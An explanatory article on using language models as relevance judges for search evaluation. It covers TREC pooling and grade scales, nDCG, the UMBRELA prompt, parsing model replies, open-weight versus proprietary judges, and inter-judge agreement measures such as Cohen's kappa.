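# LLMs as relevance judges for retrieved passages: agreement between judges, and whether open-weight models can replace proprietary ones

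## What is a relevance judge, and what are its labels used for?

A relevance judge is a language model that takes a search query and a passage and grades how well the passage answers the query. The grade is called a relevance label. Search engineers need many labels to measure the quality of a system's results and to train ranking models. For decades, people called assessors did this grading. Since late 2022, language models have done a growing share of it, at first mainly proprietary models, which outsiders could use only through the owner's service, if at all.

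### From a query to a ranked list

"What is vicarious trauma and how can it be coped with?" is a real query from Bing's search logs, and one of 301 given to research teams at TREC in 2024. TREC is a yearly evaluation of search systems organised by NIST, the US standards institute. The teams run their systems on the same queries and texts, and NIST scores the results. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) describes that year's texts. The organisers split about 11 million web documents into 113.5 million passages, using a ten-sentence window that moved forward five sentences at a time, so neighbouring passages overlap. A passage is typically 500–1000 characters long.

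For each query, a retrieval system returns a list of passages ranked by estimated relevance. In ordinary search, a person reads the list, while in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a second model writes an answer from the top passages. Because the answer depends on those passages, RAG developers often score retrieval separately from the answer, using the same kind of labels as ordinary search.

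Scoring a ranked list requires knowing which passages deserved a high place. Researchers record this in a test collection, which consists of texts, queries, and labels that connect the two. Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025) point out in *Judging the Judges* that texts and queries are fairly easy to get, since one can crawl the web for texts and draw queries from logs. The labels are harder to get, but they make a collection last, because anyone can score a new system against them without hiring assessors again. A test collection from TREC's 2004 Robust track was still in wide use sixteen years later.

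### Which passages get a label

Nobody can label 113.5 million passages for every query, so organisers usually pool results. They take the top *k* results from each system, remove duplicates, and label only what remains. In the 2024 track, the pools combined the top 20 results from each of 77 submitted lists. That could have produced 1,540 different passages per query, but the lists overlapped so much that the average pool held about 360.

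Passages outside the pool stay unlabelled, and scoring programs normally count them as not relevant. The survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) points out that if eight of a system's top ten results have no label, at most two can count as relevant, however good the other eight are. The risk of underscoring is greatest for a new kind of system that finds good passages no earlier system ranked highly. *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese test collection with pools of 20 documents per query, warns of the same bias towards the systems that fed the pool. Its assessors could add relevant documents from outside the pool but added only a few, which is somewhat reassuring.

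Deeper pools help the systems that took part. In the multilingual collection *NeuCLIRBench* (2025), every submitted list contributed at least its top 20 documents to the pool, so the top 20 of each list was fully labelled. A later system may retrieve documents that have no labels. This problem is worse in larger collections. When TREC's Deep Learning track moved to a much larger passage collection in 2021, the labelling budget ran out before the assessors had found a reasonably complete set of relevant passages. Cheap labels from a model are therefore attractive not only for replacing assessors but also for filling in missing labels later.

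### The four grades

Most passage labels in this field use the same scale, from 0 to 3. The table below gives the grade definitions from *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025), which have the same wording in *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (2020). The right-hand column gives invented examples for the query about vicarious trauma.

| Grade | Definition | A passage that would fit |
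|---|---|---|
| 0, irrelevant | Has nothing to do with the query | A page on disability insurance premiums |
| 1, related | Seems related but does not answer the query | Figures on burnout among nurses |
| 2, highly relevant | Has some answer, but an unclear one or one buried in other material | A long interview with a social worker in which one sentence explains the term |
| 3, perfectly relevant | Is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer | A short text that defines vicarious trauma and lists ways to cope with it |

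Some measures require binary labels. For those, the track counts grades 2 and 3 as relevant and 0 and 1 as not relevant, so the distinction between 1 (on topic) and 2 (contains an answer) matters most. This cutoff is a convention, and when the same track scored whole documents, it counted grade 1 as relevant too.

The definitions of the grades also change between years, so a 3 from 2023 doesn't mean the same as a 3 from 2025. In 2024 the RAG track loosened grade 3 so that a passage dedicated to the query could earn it with only a partial answer. In 2025 the track changed the scale itself (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). The queries had become requests of several sentences, so the organisers broke each one into parts and graded passages from 0 to 4 by how many parts they covered.

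Even with fixed wording, a label records somebody's opinion. If a query is about attacks by black bears, whether a passage about grizzlies is relevant depends on what the searcher wanted, which the query alone may not make clear. TREC traditionally handles this by having the assessor who wrote a query also label its results, which makes that assessor the authority on what the query meant. This is impossible with queries from a search log, so the assessor and the judge both have to guess what the searcher wanted.

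### From labels to a score

The most common way to turn grades into a score for a ranked list is nDCG@*k*, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the top *k* results. Each passage contributes its grade, divided by a discount that grows with its rank. The sum is the DCG. Dividing it by the DCG of the best possible ordering (the ideal DCG, or IDCG) gives a number between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{DCG@}k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \mathrm{nDCG@}k=\frac{\mathrm{DCG@}k}{\mathrm{IDCG@}k}$$

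Here $g_i$ is the grade of the passage at rank $i$. The discounts for the first three ranks are 1, 1.585 and 2.

Suppose a system returns three passages, the only ones in the pool, and a judge grades them 3, 0 and 2 in rank order. The DCG is 3/1 + 0/1.585 + 2/2 = 4.00. The ideal order is 3, 2, 0, with a DCG of 3/1 + 2/1.585 + 0/2 = 4.26. The score is therefore 4.00/4.26, or 0.94, which is below 1 because the useless passage is ranked second instead of last.

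Now suppose a second judge grades the same passages and differs only on the middle one, giving it a 2. The grades are 3, 2, 2, which is already the best possible order, so the nDCG is 1.00 even though the system has not changed.

The label on the disputed passage decides which of two systems scores higher on this query. If a rival system returns the same three passages with the last two swapped, it wins 1.00 to 0.94 under the first judge's labels and ties under the second's. Had the second judge given the disputed passage a 3, the original system would have won, 1.00 to 0.98.

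The example uses the grade itself as the gain, but many evaluations use $2^{g}-1$, which gives more weight to top grades and would turn the 0.94 into 0.96. An nDCG score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which gain was used. Evaluators also average over many queries. The 2023 Deep Learning track had 82, so a change from 0.94 to 1.00 on one query would move a system's average by less than 0.001. Averaging can cancel out scattered disagreements between judges, but it may not cancel out disagreements that all lean in the same direction or favour one kind of system.

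### Why models took over much of the labelling

The first reason to use LLMs as relevance judges is cost. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) report that in one track of TREC-8, 129 systems and 50 queries produced a pool of more than 86,000 documents. Assessors took over 700 hours to label them at a cost of about $15,000, or roughly half a minute and 17 cents per document. In early 2023 the same researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a pool of 10,828 passages from the 2021 Deep Learning track for $111.90, about a cent per label. An earlier project of similar scope had paid people 25 cents per label.

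Microsoft's search engine Bing supplies the comparison from industry. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, set four kinds of labeller side by side, with the typical crowd worker as the baseline:

| Labeller | Accuracy | Time to get labels | Throughput | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft employees | +24% | hours to days | 1/100 | 8 times |
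| Best crowd workers | +19% | hours to days | 1/15 | 5 times |
| Typical crowd workers | baseline | hours | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | minutes to hours | 10 times | 1/20 |

On these numbers, the model cost 160 times less than an employee and was slightly more accurate. The accuracy measure is sensible because it uses feedback from the people who typed the queries. However, the figures come from the company that runs the system and depend on its contracts and training, and the GPT-4 row reflects the best prompt from private experiments that outsiders cannot repeat. The cost saving is large enough to be credible despite these limitations, but the lead in accuracy is too small to be.

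Faster labelling let Bing's team label more results and so measure smaller differences between systems. When they retrained parts of their ranker on the model's labels, they estimated that they gained about six months' worth of improvement in one step. In the 2024 RAG track, an LLM judge labelled all 301 queries, while human assessors labelled 27 entirely by hand and 59 more with some help from a model.

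Bing had been using models alongside expert labellers for most of its offline measurements since late 2022, but the public discussion began with Faggioli and colleagues in April 2023. They found only fair agreement between GPT-3.5 and TREC's assessors (measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement), though the same system ranked first under both sets of labels. Thomas and colleagues made Bing's practice public that September, in a paper later presented at SIGIR 2024, but they had used an in-house GPT-4 that outsiders could not obtain. In June 2024, Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) released *UMBRELA*, an open toolkit that reproduced the method with OpenAI's public GPT-4o. Its prompt, the instructions given with each query and passage, became a common starting point, and TREC's RAG track used the toolkit the same year. For a challenge at SIGIR 2024, eight teams produced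 most of the 42 sets of labels that Rahmani and colleagues later published, using judges from both the GPT and Llama families. Researchers still disagree about whether models can replace assessors. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, found positions ranging from complete rejection to support for full replacement.

### Open-weight and proprietary judges

A language model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. The owner of a proprietary model keeps the weights private and offers a service through which users send text and receive replies. Llama 3, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS are open-weight, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are proprietary. A company can offer both kinds, as OpenAI does with GPT-OSS and GPT-4o.

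UMBRELA's code and prompt are public, but in its original form the toolkit sends every passage to GPT-4o, which is not an open-weight model. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) tests other models on the same four-grade task. The 2025 TREC RAG track took its automatic labels from two proprietary models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from the open-weight models Qwen3 and GPT-OSS (in two sizes). NIST's assessors labeled passages for 22 of that year's 105 queries.

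For a single test collection, saving money is a weak reason to replace a working proprietary judge with an open-weight one. At the 2023 rate of a cent per label, the roughly 108,000 passages in the 2024 RAG pools would have cost about $1,100 to label. The cost matters more to a company that labels new results all the time. But an open-weight judge replaces the fee per call with the cost of machines, so the saving depends on how heavily the machines are used.

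Privacy can matter more for a hospital or law firm that wants to test its internal search. It may be unable to show the documents to outside assessors, and may have the same objection to sending them to another company's service. Thomas and colleagues suggested private collections as a future use for judges, but noted that their experiments on public web text could not show whether this would work. Running an open-weight judge on the organisation's own machines at least removes the need to send the text anywhere.

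The remaining reason is that a research group can keep a copy of an open-weight model and go back to the same weights whenever it likes. Researchers may score systems against the same test collection for decades, and may want to add labels to it years after the first batch. The owner of a proprietary model can update or retire it in the meantime, and then the new labels come from a different judge. Bing's engineers watch for such changes by relabelling a large fixed set of queries and expecting the same answers from day to day.

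## How does a model turn a query and a passage into a label?

Most judges use a fixed prompt. A program pastes the query and one passage into the prompt, sends the text to the model, and searches the reply for a number. UMBRELA's prompt, the usual example, has fewer than 300 words.

### The UMBRELA prompt, step by step

The prompt has five parts, in this order:

1. The scale. The model must give a whole number from 0 to 3, with TREC's four grade definitions almost word for word.
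2. A second description of the same scale, under the heading "Important Instruction". Here a 3 is for a passage that "only and entirely refers to the topic", a 2 for one with something very important plus extra material, a 1 for one that is somewhat related, and a 0 for everything else.
3. The query and the passage.
4. The steps. The model should consider the intent behind the search, measure how well the passage matches a likely intent (M), measure how trustworthy the passage is (T), weigh these two aspects, and decide on a final score (O).
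5. The output format, which is `##final score:` followed by the number, without any reasoning.

Parts 1 and 2 don't quite match, because TREC's definitions depend on whether the passage answers the query, while the second description depends on whether it stays on topic. A passage about who coined the term "vicarious trauma" and how the idea spread among researchers would get a 1 under the TREC wording, because it contains no definition and no advice on coping, but a 3 under the second wording, because it never leaves the topic. Two models could reasonably resolve that conflict in different ways.

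The steps in part 4 come from Bing's prompt, with one change. Thomas and colleagues had their model write the partial scores M and T before the final score O, while UMBRELA's format has room only for O. Since a language model generates each word based on the words before it, an M or T that it never writes down may have no effect on the label. T is an odd fit in any case, because TREC's definitions don't mention trustworthiness and the judge sees only a few sentences of text, with no source, author or date.

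Bing's researchers named their best prompt DNA, for description, narrative and aspects. The description and narrative are longer statements of what the searcher wants, which TREC's older collections supply with each query. Upadhyay and colleagues kept the name, but their queries come from a search log and have no description or narrative, so only the aspects part still applies.

They also kept Bing's settings, most importantly a temperature of 0. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and the temperature controls how randomly the software chooses a token. At 0 it always takes the most probable one, so the same passage should get the same label on a second run.

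Each prompt contains only one passage. The order of the other results for the query therefore can't affect the label, but the judge also can't compare two passages that both seem to deserve a 2. Labeling every passage for an average query in the 2024 RAG track takes about 360 calls.

### Reading the reply

In *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*, Naghmeh Farzi and Laura Dietz ran the unchanged prompt on four open-weight models and wrote their own parser, a small program that extracts the grade from each reply to use as the label. The parser tries three patterns in turn and returns 0 if none fits. The last reply in the table is invented.

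| Reply | Pattern that fits | Label |
|---|---|---|
| `##final score: 2` | the requested format | 2 |
| `##M: 2 ##T: 2 ##O: 2` | the letter O and a number | 2 |
| `3` | a number on its own | 3 |
| "This passage answers the query well." | none | 0 |

The fallbacks are there because models often ignore the requested format. One query from TREC's 2020 Deep Learning track asks for the best foods to lower cholesterol. The passage being judged explains that soluble fibre lowers cholesterol and lists foods that contain it, such as oat bran, barley, nuts and beans, then describes insoluble fibre and where to find it. TREC's assessor gave the passage a 2, which fits the definition well because it contains the answer along with other material. Farzi and Dietz thought one could also argue for a 3.

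Meta's LLaMA-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, began with a line announcing the scores, gave T a 3 and ended with an O of 2. The larger LLaMA-3.3-70B gave M, T and O a 2 each. DeepSeek V3 wrote `##final score: 2`. FLAN-T5-large, a small Google model with 783 million parameters, wrote only "3". All four rated the passage relevant, and three matched the assessor's score exactly, but only DeepSeek V3 used the format in the prompt. A parser that accepted only that format would have recorded a 0 for the other three.

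### How a format failure passes for a wrong judgment

The parser's label file holds only a query, a passage and a number, so a 0 from an unreadable reply looks the same as a 0 from a judge that found the passage irrelevant. If the assessor gave that passage a 2, the 0 counts as a missed relevant passage, even though the judge may have graded it correctly in a form the parser couldn't read.

With the UMBRELA prompt and the parser above, 1.59% to 1.87% of LLaMA-3-8B's replies were unreadable, depending on the year of the data. The rate was at most 0.05% for FLAN-T5-large and zero for LLaMA-3.3-70B and DeepSeek V3. There is no comparable figure for GPT-4o because Farzi and Dietz copied its results from the original UMBRELA paper without running the model again.

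In the 2020 data, assessors labelled 11,386 passages and gave 68% of them a 0. LLaMA-3-8B's failure rate produces about 200 automatic zeros on this data. If failures are equally likely for relevant and irrelevant passages, around 135 of these zeros match the assessors' label by chance and 65 look like errors. Those 65 all lower the grades, which hides a little of the leniency that most judges show.

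Farzi and Dietz say that the ability to follow the format contributes significantly to the gap between small and large models, but failure rates below 2% can't explain much of that gap. Misread replies, which the invalid rate doesn't count, might explain more. For example, LLaMA-3-8B once answered "1: 2", and a rule that accepts a number on its own could take either digit as the grade.

In *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) ran Bing's prompt on eleven open-weight models. Each model labelled the same 3,000 documents from TREC's 2004 Robust track. One model produced 1,515 unusable replies, and its Cohen's kappa with the assessors was 0.24 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give). The other ten had at most 43 unusable replies each and kappas between 0.63 and 0.80. The first model's low kappa may reflect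 poor judgement of relevance, but half its replies contained no usable label. Keller and colleagues attribute the errors to running the models without guided decoding, which blocks any token that would break the required format.

Bing's team dropped unreadable replies, which affected only 90 of 96,000 labels. This keeps them out of the agreement figures, but it helps less when researchers use the labels to score search systems, because an unlabelled passage then counts as not relevant. Anyone comparing judges needs the number of failures as well as the kappa.

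### Changing the wording

How much does the prompt matter? Thomas and colleagues built 32 versions of theirs by switching five features on and off, and had an in-house GPT-4 label the 3,000 Robust documents with each one. Kappa on binary labels ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. This is the average effect of each feature:

| Feature | Change in kappa |
|---|---|
| Scoring topic match and trustworthiness before the final score | +0.21 |
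| Adding TREC's narrative | +0.06 |
| Adding TREC's description | +0.01 |
| Telling the model that it is a search quality rater | −0.04 |
| Having the model simulate five raters in one reply | −0.13 |

Thomas and colleagues suspected that the gain in the first row came more from working in steps than from the choice of aspects. If so, UMBRELA loses some of the benefit by having the model output only the final score.

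They then took the best version and paraphrased its instructions 42 times. Kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, a spread as wide as the effect of the most useful feature, and they could see no pattern in which wordings did better. The choice of wording did carry over to new documents. When they picked the best paraphrase on a random half of the data, it beat the original on the other half in 989 of 1,000 trials. These results come from one collection and one model.

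The UMBRELA repository also contains a shorter "basic" prompt, which omits the intent and trustworthiness steps and has the model explain its reasoning before labeling. When Farzi and Dietz tried it on LLaMA-3-8B, four-grade kappa stayed within 0.015 of the standard prompt's in all three years of data. They concluded that small differences in wording matter little compared with the choice of model, but two prompts on one weak judge are limited evidence against Bing's results with 42 paraphrases. The test also changed two things at once, so a gain from reasoning could have cancelled a loss from the missing steps.

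### One question per criterion

Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, split the task across several calls. The model grades the passage from 0 to 3 on each of four criteria, one call at a time:

- exactness: how precisely the passage answers the query
- coverage: how much of the passage deals with the query
- topicality: whether it is about the same subject as the whole query
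- contextual fit: whether it gives relevant background

In a fifth call, the model receives the query, the passage and the four grades, and outputs the final label. A simpler variant adds up the grades and converts the total to a label, with 10–12 points giving a 3, 7–9 a 2, 5–6 a 1 and anything lower a 0.

Farzi and Dietz give the example of a query asking whether larger lobsters get tougher when cooked. A passage that warns against overcooking the tails got 1 for exactness and 2 for each of the other three criteria. A second passage, on why a chef prefers the knuckle meat, got 2 for topicality and 1 for each of the others. The final labels were 2 and 1, the same as the assessor's. Adding up the grades gives 7 and 5, which lead to the same labels.

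Farzi and Dietz compared methods mainly by how well each method's labels rank search systems. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 1 when two sets of labels put the systems in exactly the same order. The table covers the criteria method with a fifth call, UMBRELA, and the short yes-or-no prompt of Faggioli and colleagues. Each cell gives tau for the 2019, 2020 and 2023 Deep Learning data.

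| Judge | UMBRELA prompt | Yes-or-no prompt | Four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.86 / 0.72 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.86 / 0.91 | 0.92 / 0.87 / 0.92 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.89 / 0.87 / 0.93 | 0.87 / 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.87 / 0.87 / 0.95 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 0.87 / 0.91 / 0.95 | 0.77 / 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.86 / 0.93 / 0.95 |

For the smallest model, the short prompt and the criteria both beat UMBRELA's prompt every year. For the largest, the short prompt was worse every year and the criteria made little difference. Small models seem to do better with one simple question at a time, while large ones seem able to use the longer instructions. The choice of criteria may not matter much, since with LLaMA-3-8B on the 2020 data, grades for contextual fit alone gave a tau of 0.91, against 0.87 for all four criteria together.

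On LLaMA-3-8B, the method took about 5.4 times as long as UMBRELA, though Farzi and Dietz expect that running calls in parallel would narrow the gap. The labels were also poor, even where the system ranking was excellent. On the 2023 data, where tau was 0.95, LLaMA-3-8B matched the assessor's exact grade for only 39% of passages. It gave 60% of passages a 2 or 3, while the assessors gave those grades to 27%. A developer could still use these labels to find the best system, but they would be a bad choice for training a ranker.

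### Saying more about what the searcher wants

An assessor who writes a TREC topic supplies a title, a description and a narrative. For the title "hubble telescope achievements", the narrative limits relevance to scientific achievements, so a document that covers only shortcomings and repairs isn't relevant. A judge given a query from a search log has only the equivalent of the title.

Keller and colleagues tested whether a model could write the missing parts. Four open-weight models, two sizes each of GPT-OSS and Qwen3, turned queries into full topics, either from the query alone or with up to five relevant and five non-relevant passages as examples. The same models then judged passages using the new topics in place of the bare query. The study produced more than 50,000 topics and 1.7 million labels. The table shows kappa on the full scale for the largest judge, GPT-OSS-120b.

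| What the judge knows about the need | Robust 2004 | Deep Learning 2019 | Deep Learning 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What TREC supplies | 0.56 (full topic) | 0.41 (query only) | 0.39 (query only) |
| Topic written by a model from the query | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Topic written by a model from the query, one relevant and one non-relevant passage | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

A topic written from the query alone barely raised kappa on the 2020 data and lowered it on the 2019 data. This makes sense because the model writing the topic had no information that the judge lacked. The improvement came from the labeled examples, so the method needs a person to provide at least two labels per query. On the Robust data, no model-written topic brought GPT-OSS-120b close to its performance with the assessors' own topics.

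Fuller topics also made the four judges less lenient. They graded 71% of the 2019 passages above 0 when given only the query and 60% when given a full topic, compared with 44% for the assessors. The judges also agreed slightly more with one another when given full topics. Keller and colleagues also tested how well the labels would rank a system that had not contributed to the pool, by removing each team's unique contributions and ranking the systems again. The ranking was a little more stable with full topics, mostly when the score covered 1,000 results per query. When the score covered only the top 10, the ranking was already stable without full topics.

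Using the same model to write the topic and judge the passages made almost no difference. The choice of judge mattered more. Qwen3-30B agreed with assessors more than GPT-OSS-120b did on the Robust documents but less on the Deep Learning passages.

### Yes or no, grades, facts or pairs

A label doesn't have to start as a grade. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, compared five ways of getting a relevance judgment from GPT-4o, using existing prompts wherever they could:

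- a yes-or-no question, with the prompt of Faggioli and colleagues
- a grade from UMBRELA
- the Exam method, in which the model writes ten questions from the query and then checks how well the passage answers each
- AutoNuggetizer, in which the model collects up to 20 key facts from passages already known to be relevant, then checks which of them the passage supports
- a pairwise comparison, in which the model picks the more relevant of two passages

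They asked each pairwise question twice, with the passages swapped, and recorded a tie if the answers conflicted. To avoid the expense of comparing every possible pair, they sampled fewer than seven pairs per passage. The data came from the Deep Learning tracks of 2019 to 2021 and from ANTIQUE, a set of questions from Yahoo Answers.

The first test took pairs of passages that the assessors had graded differently and checked whether the method put them in the same order. When one passage had the query's top grade and the other was irrelevant, the pairwise method agreed with the assessors 91% of the time and UMBRELA 79%. When a top-grade passage was paired with a moderately relevant one, the pairwise method still agreed 71% of the time. The yes-or-no method gave both passages the same label 77% of the time, as expected with only two labels.

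The second test was whether each method ranks search systems in the same order as the assessors' nDCG@10 does. The methods produce scores on different scales, so Arabzadeh and Clarke used a measure that depends only on the order of passages. The first row of the table shows how well that measure does with the assessors' own labels, which is roughly the best any method could achieve.

| Source of the labels | Tau, 2019 | Tau, 2020 | Tau, 2021 |
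|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | 0.953 | 0.956 | 0.916 |
| Yes or no | 0.869 | 0.922 | 0.904 |
| UMBRELA grade | 0.920 | 0.894 | 0.890 |
| Exam, best-answered question | 0.881 | 0.890 | 0.863 |
| AutoNuggetizer, all facts | 0.863 | 0.866 | 0.769 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.911 | 0.852 | 0.816 |

The pairwise method was best at ordering passages and fell behind at ordering systems in 2020 and 2021. Arabzadeh and Clarke point out that the assessors' ranking of systems rests on grades, so the comparison may favour methods that imitate grading. These results give little reason to use anything more elaborate than one grade or one yes-or-no answer per passage, at least for comparing systems. The published analysis covers only GPT-4o, so it doesn't show whether a small open-weight judge would gain more from the elaborate methods, as FLAN-T5-large did from separate criteria.

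### Combining judges and fine-tuning them

Simulating five raters in one reply made Bing's labels worse. The raters weren't independent, because the model could see the earlier scores when it wrote each new one. Combining labels from separate models should work better in principle, since their errors may partly cancel out. In their paper on criteria, Farzi and Dietz report that ensembles of large models do slightly better than a single judge, though ensembles multiply the number of calls.

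Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, here on passages that people have already labelled. In the 2024 challenge that Rahmani and colleagues describe, a heavily fine-tuned entry had the highest tau of the leading submissions, 0.952. Farzi and Dietz's criteria method, which used LLaMA-3-8B with no extra training, came second with 0.948. The test had only 25 queries, so a gap of 0.004 is not meaningful, and even the weakest of the fifteen leading entries reached 0.91. The comparison therefore provides little evidence on whether fine-tuning is worth the effort.

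### Turning a re-ranker into a judge

Search engineers have been fine-tuning models to predict relevance for years, in the form of re-rankers. A re-ranker takes the passages that a fast first search has found, scores each one against the query, and sorts them again. Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, tried eight of them as judges, all open-weight. They came from three families:

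- monoT5, with 220 million to 3 billion parameters, which answers "true" or "false"
- RankLLaMA, with 7 or 13 billion, which gives a score with no upper or lower limit
- Rank1, with 7 to 32 billion, which writes out its reasoning and then answers "true" or "false"

For monoT5, the score is the probability of "true" when only the two answers compete. If the model's raw scores for them are $z_{\text{true}}$ and $z_{\text{false}}$, then

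$$s=\frac{e^{z_{\text{true}}}}{e^{z_{\text{true}}}+e^{z_{\text{false}}}}$$

There are two ways to get a label. The first uses the model's answer directly, so "true" means relevant. For monoT5, this amounts to calling a passage relevant when $s$ is above 0.5. The second calls a passage relevant when $s \ge t$ for a chosen threshold $t$, which also works for RankLLaMA. Meng and colleagues picked the threshold that worked best on one year of Deep Learning data and applied it to another year. The threshold method therefore needs some labels from assessors. Both methods give only binary labels.

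Meng and colleagues report that their judges matched or beat UMBRELA with GPT-4o in roughly 40% to 50% of cases. That figure is generous because it seems to count the best re-ranker for each year. When they used the models' direct answers, at least one of the six judges matched UMBRELA's kappa in two of the five years. When each judge was compared separately, UMBRELA had the higher kappa in 27 of 30 comparisons, and only Rank1 models ever equalled it.

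Rank1 was the strongest family. On the 2022 data, Rank1-7B's direct answers reached a kappa of 0.425, while none of the monoT5 judges got above 0.28. This is the best evidence here that reasoning before the label helps, but Rank1 also has more parameters than monoT5 and a different underlying model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Larger Rank1 models weren't much better, and the 7-billion-parameter version often agreed with assessors more than they did. Another weakness of re-rankers as judges is that they tend to favour their own rankings.

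The best threshold can also change from one dataset to another. When Meng and colleagues scored systems by how high the first relevant passage appeared, RankLLaMA-13B's best threshold was about 5 on the 2022 data and about 0 on the 2023 data. Reusing the 2022 threshold on the 2023 data would have produced a noticeably worse ranking of systems. Rank1's scores mostly lie very close to 0 or 1, so almost any threshold in between gives the same labels.

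## How is agreement between two judges calculated and read?

To compare two judges, a researcher has both label the same passages and counts how often each pair of grades occurs. Raw agreement, Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are all calculated from these counts. The calculation is the same when one judge is a human assessor.

### From a table of counts to kappa

Suppose judges A and B each grade the same 100 passages from 0 to 3. This table shows an invented result, with A's grades in the rows and B's in the columns.

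| | B gives 0 | B gives 1 | B gives 2 | B gives 3 | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 0 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| A gives 1 | 2 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| A gives 2 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 6 | 20 |
| A gives 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| B's total | 42 | 25 | 18 | 15 | 100 |

Both judges gave the same grade to each passage on the diagonal. There are 40 + 13 + 12 + 9 = 74 of them, so raw agreement, written $P_o$ for "observed", is 0.74.

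Raw agreement can mislead because two judges would agree on some passages even if neither read them. If they picked labels at random, they would agree half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three. Chance agreement is higher when one label is very common. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), a survey of agreement measures, gives an example in which 95% of items belong to one category. Two people who assigned categories at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of the items, so a raw agreement of 90% would be worse than chance.

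Jacob Cohen's kappa, from 1960, corrects for this. Let $P_e$ be the agreement expected by chance. Then $1-P_e$ is the most that two judges could achieve beyond chance, and $P_o-P_e$ is what they did achieve. Kappa is the second as a share of the first:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

"Chance" has a narrow meaning here. Kappa compares the real judges with two imaginary ones that use each grade exactly as often as A and B do but ignore the passages. A gives a 0 to 50% of passages and B to 42%. If the two choose independently, both give a 0 to 0.50 × 0.42 = 21% of passages. The same multiplication for the other grades, added up, gives

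$$P_e=0.50\times0.42+0.20\times0.25+0.20\times0.18+0.10\times0.15=0.311$$

and so $\kappa=(0.74-0.311)/(1-0.311)=0.62$.

Cohen's kappa uses each judge's own grade frequencies to calculate $P_e$, which matters when one judge is more lenient than the other. Scott's pi averages the two judges' frequencies and assumes both share them. Pi and kappa are usually close in practice, and both round to 0.62 for this table. An older coefficient, S, treats all grades as equally likely, which makes $P_e$ 0.25 here and the coefficient 0.65. Adding a fifth grade that nobody uses would raise S to 0.68 with no change in the labels.

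Kappa is negative when the judges agree less often than chance would predict. Kappa is lower than raw agreement whenever agreement is imperfect and $P_e$ is above zero. Given kappa and raw agreement, a reader can calculate chance agreement as $P_e=(P_o-\kappa)/(1-\kappa)$, which is a useful check on published figures.

The figures in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) fail this check. The paper tested 21 judges on a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers. On the benchmark MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 0.849 with human labels and a kappa of 0.511, which implies a chance agreement of 0.69. But Norman and colleagues describe the benchmark's three labels (first answer, second answer, tie) as balanced, which should put chance agreement near 0.33. They say that balanced labels raise chance agreement, when in fact balance lowers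 it. A more likely explanation is that their raw figure leaves out every comparison that the human called a tie, while the kappa seems to include them. If so, part of the "deflation" they measure between raw agreement and kappa comes from calculating the two on different sets of items.

### Three kappas from the same labels

The calculation behind the 0.62 gives a disagreement between 0 and 1 the same weight as one between 0 and 3. There are two common ways to reduce this problem.

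The first is to reduce the grades to relevant and not relevant before counting. With grades 2 and 3 as relevant, both judges call 28 of the 100 passages relevant and 65 not relevant. Of the other 7, A alone calls 2 relevant and B alone calls 5 relevant. Raw agreement rises to 0.93, chance agreement to 0.568 and kappa to 0.84, because 19 of the 26 disagreements were between grades 0 and 1 or between grades 2 and 3, and these no longer count as disagreements.

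The second is weighted kappa, which Cohen added in 1968. Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, place the original coefficient among measures for labels with no natural order. Relevance grades do have an order, so the weighted version suits them better. It gives each pair of grades a weight $w_{ij}$ that is larger the further apart they are, and compares the average weight observed with the average expected by chance:

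$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,a_i\,b_j}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the share of passages that A graded $i$ and B graded $j$, $a_i$ is the share that A graded $i$, and $b_j$ is the share that B graded $j$. If every disagreement has weight 1, this is ordinary kappa. Quadratic weights, $w_{ij}=(i-j)^2$, are common, and they make a gap of three grades count nine times as much as a gap of one.

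In the example all 26 disagreements are one grade apart, so the average observed weight is 0.26. The imaginary pair would often be two or three grades apart, and their average is 2.31. Quadratic-weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.26/2.31 = 0.89. Nothing about the labels has changed:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement on exact grades | 0.74 |
| Four-grade kappa | 0.62 |
| Binary kappa, only grade 3 counts as relevant | 0.68 |
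| Binary kappa, grade 1 and above | 0.76 |
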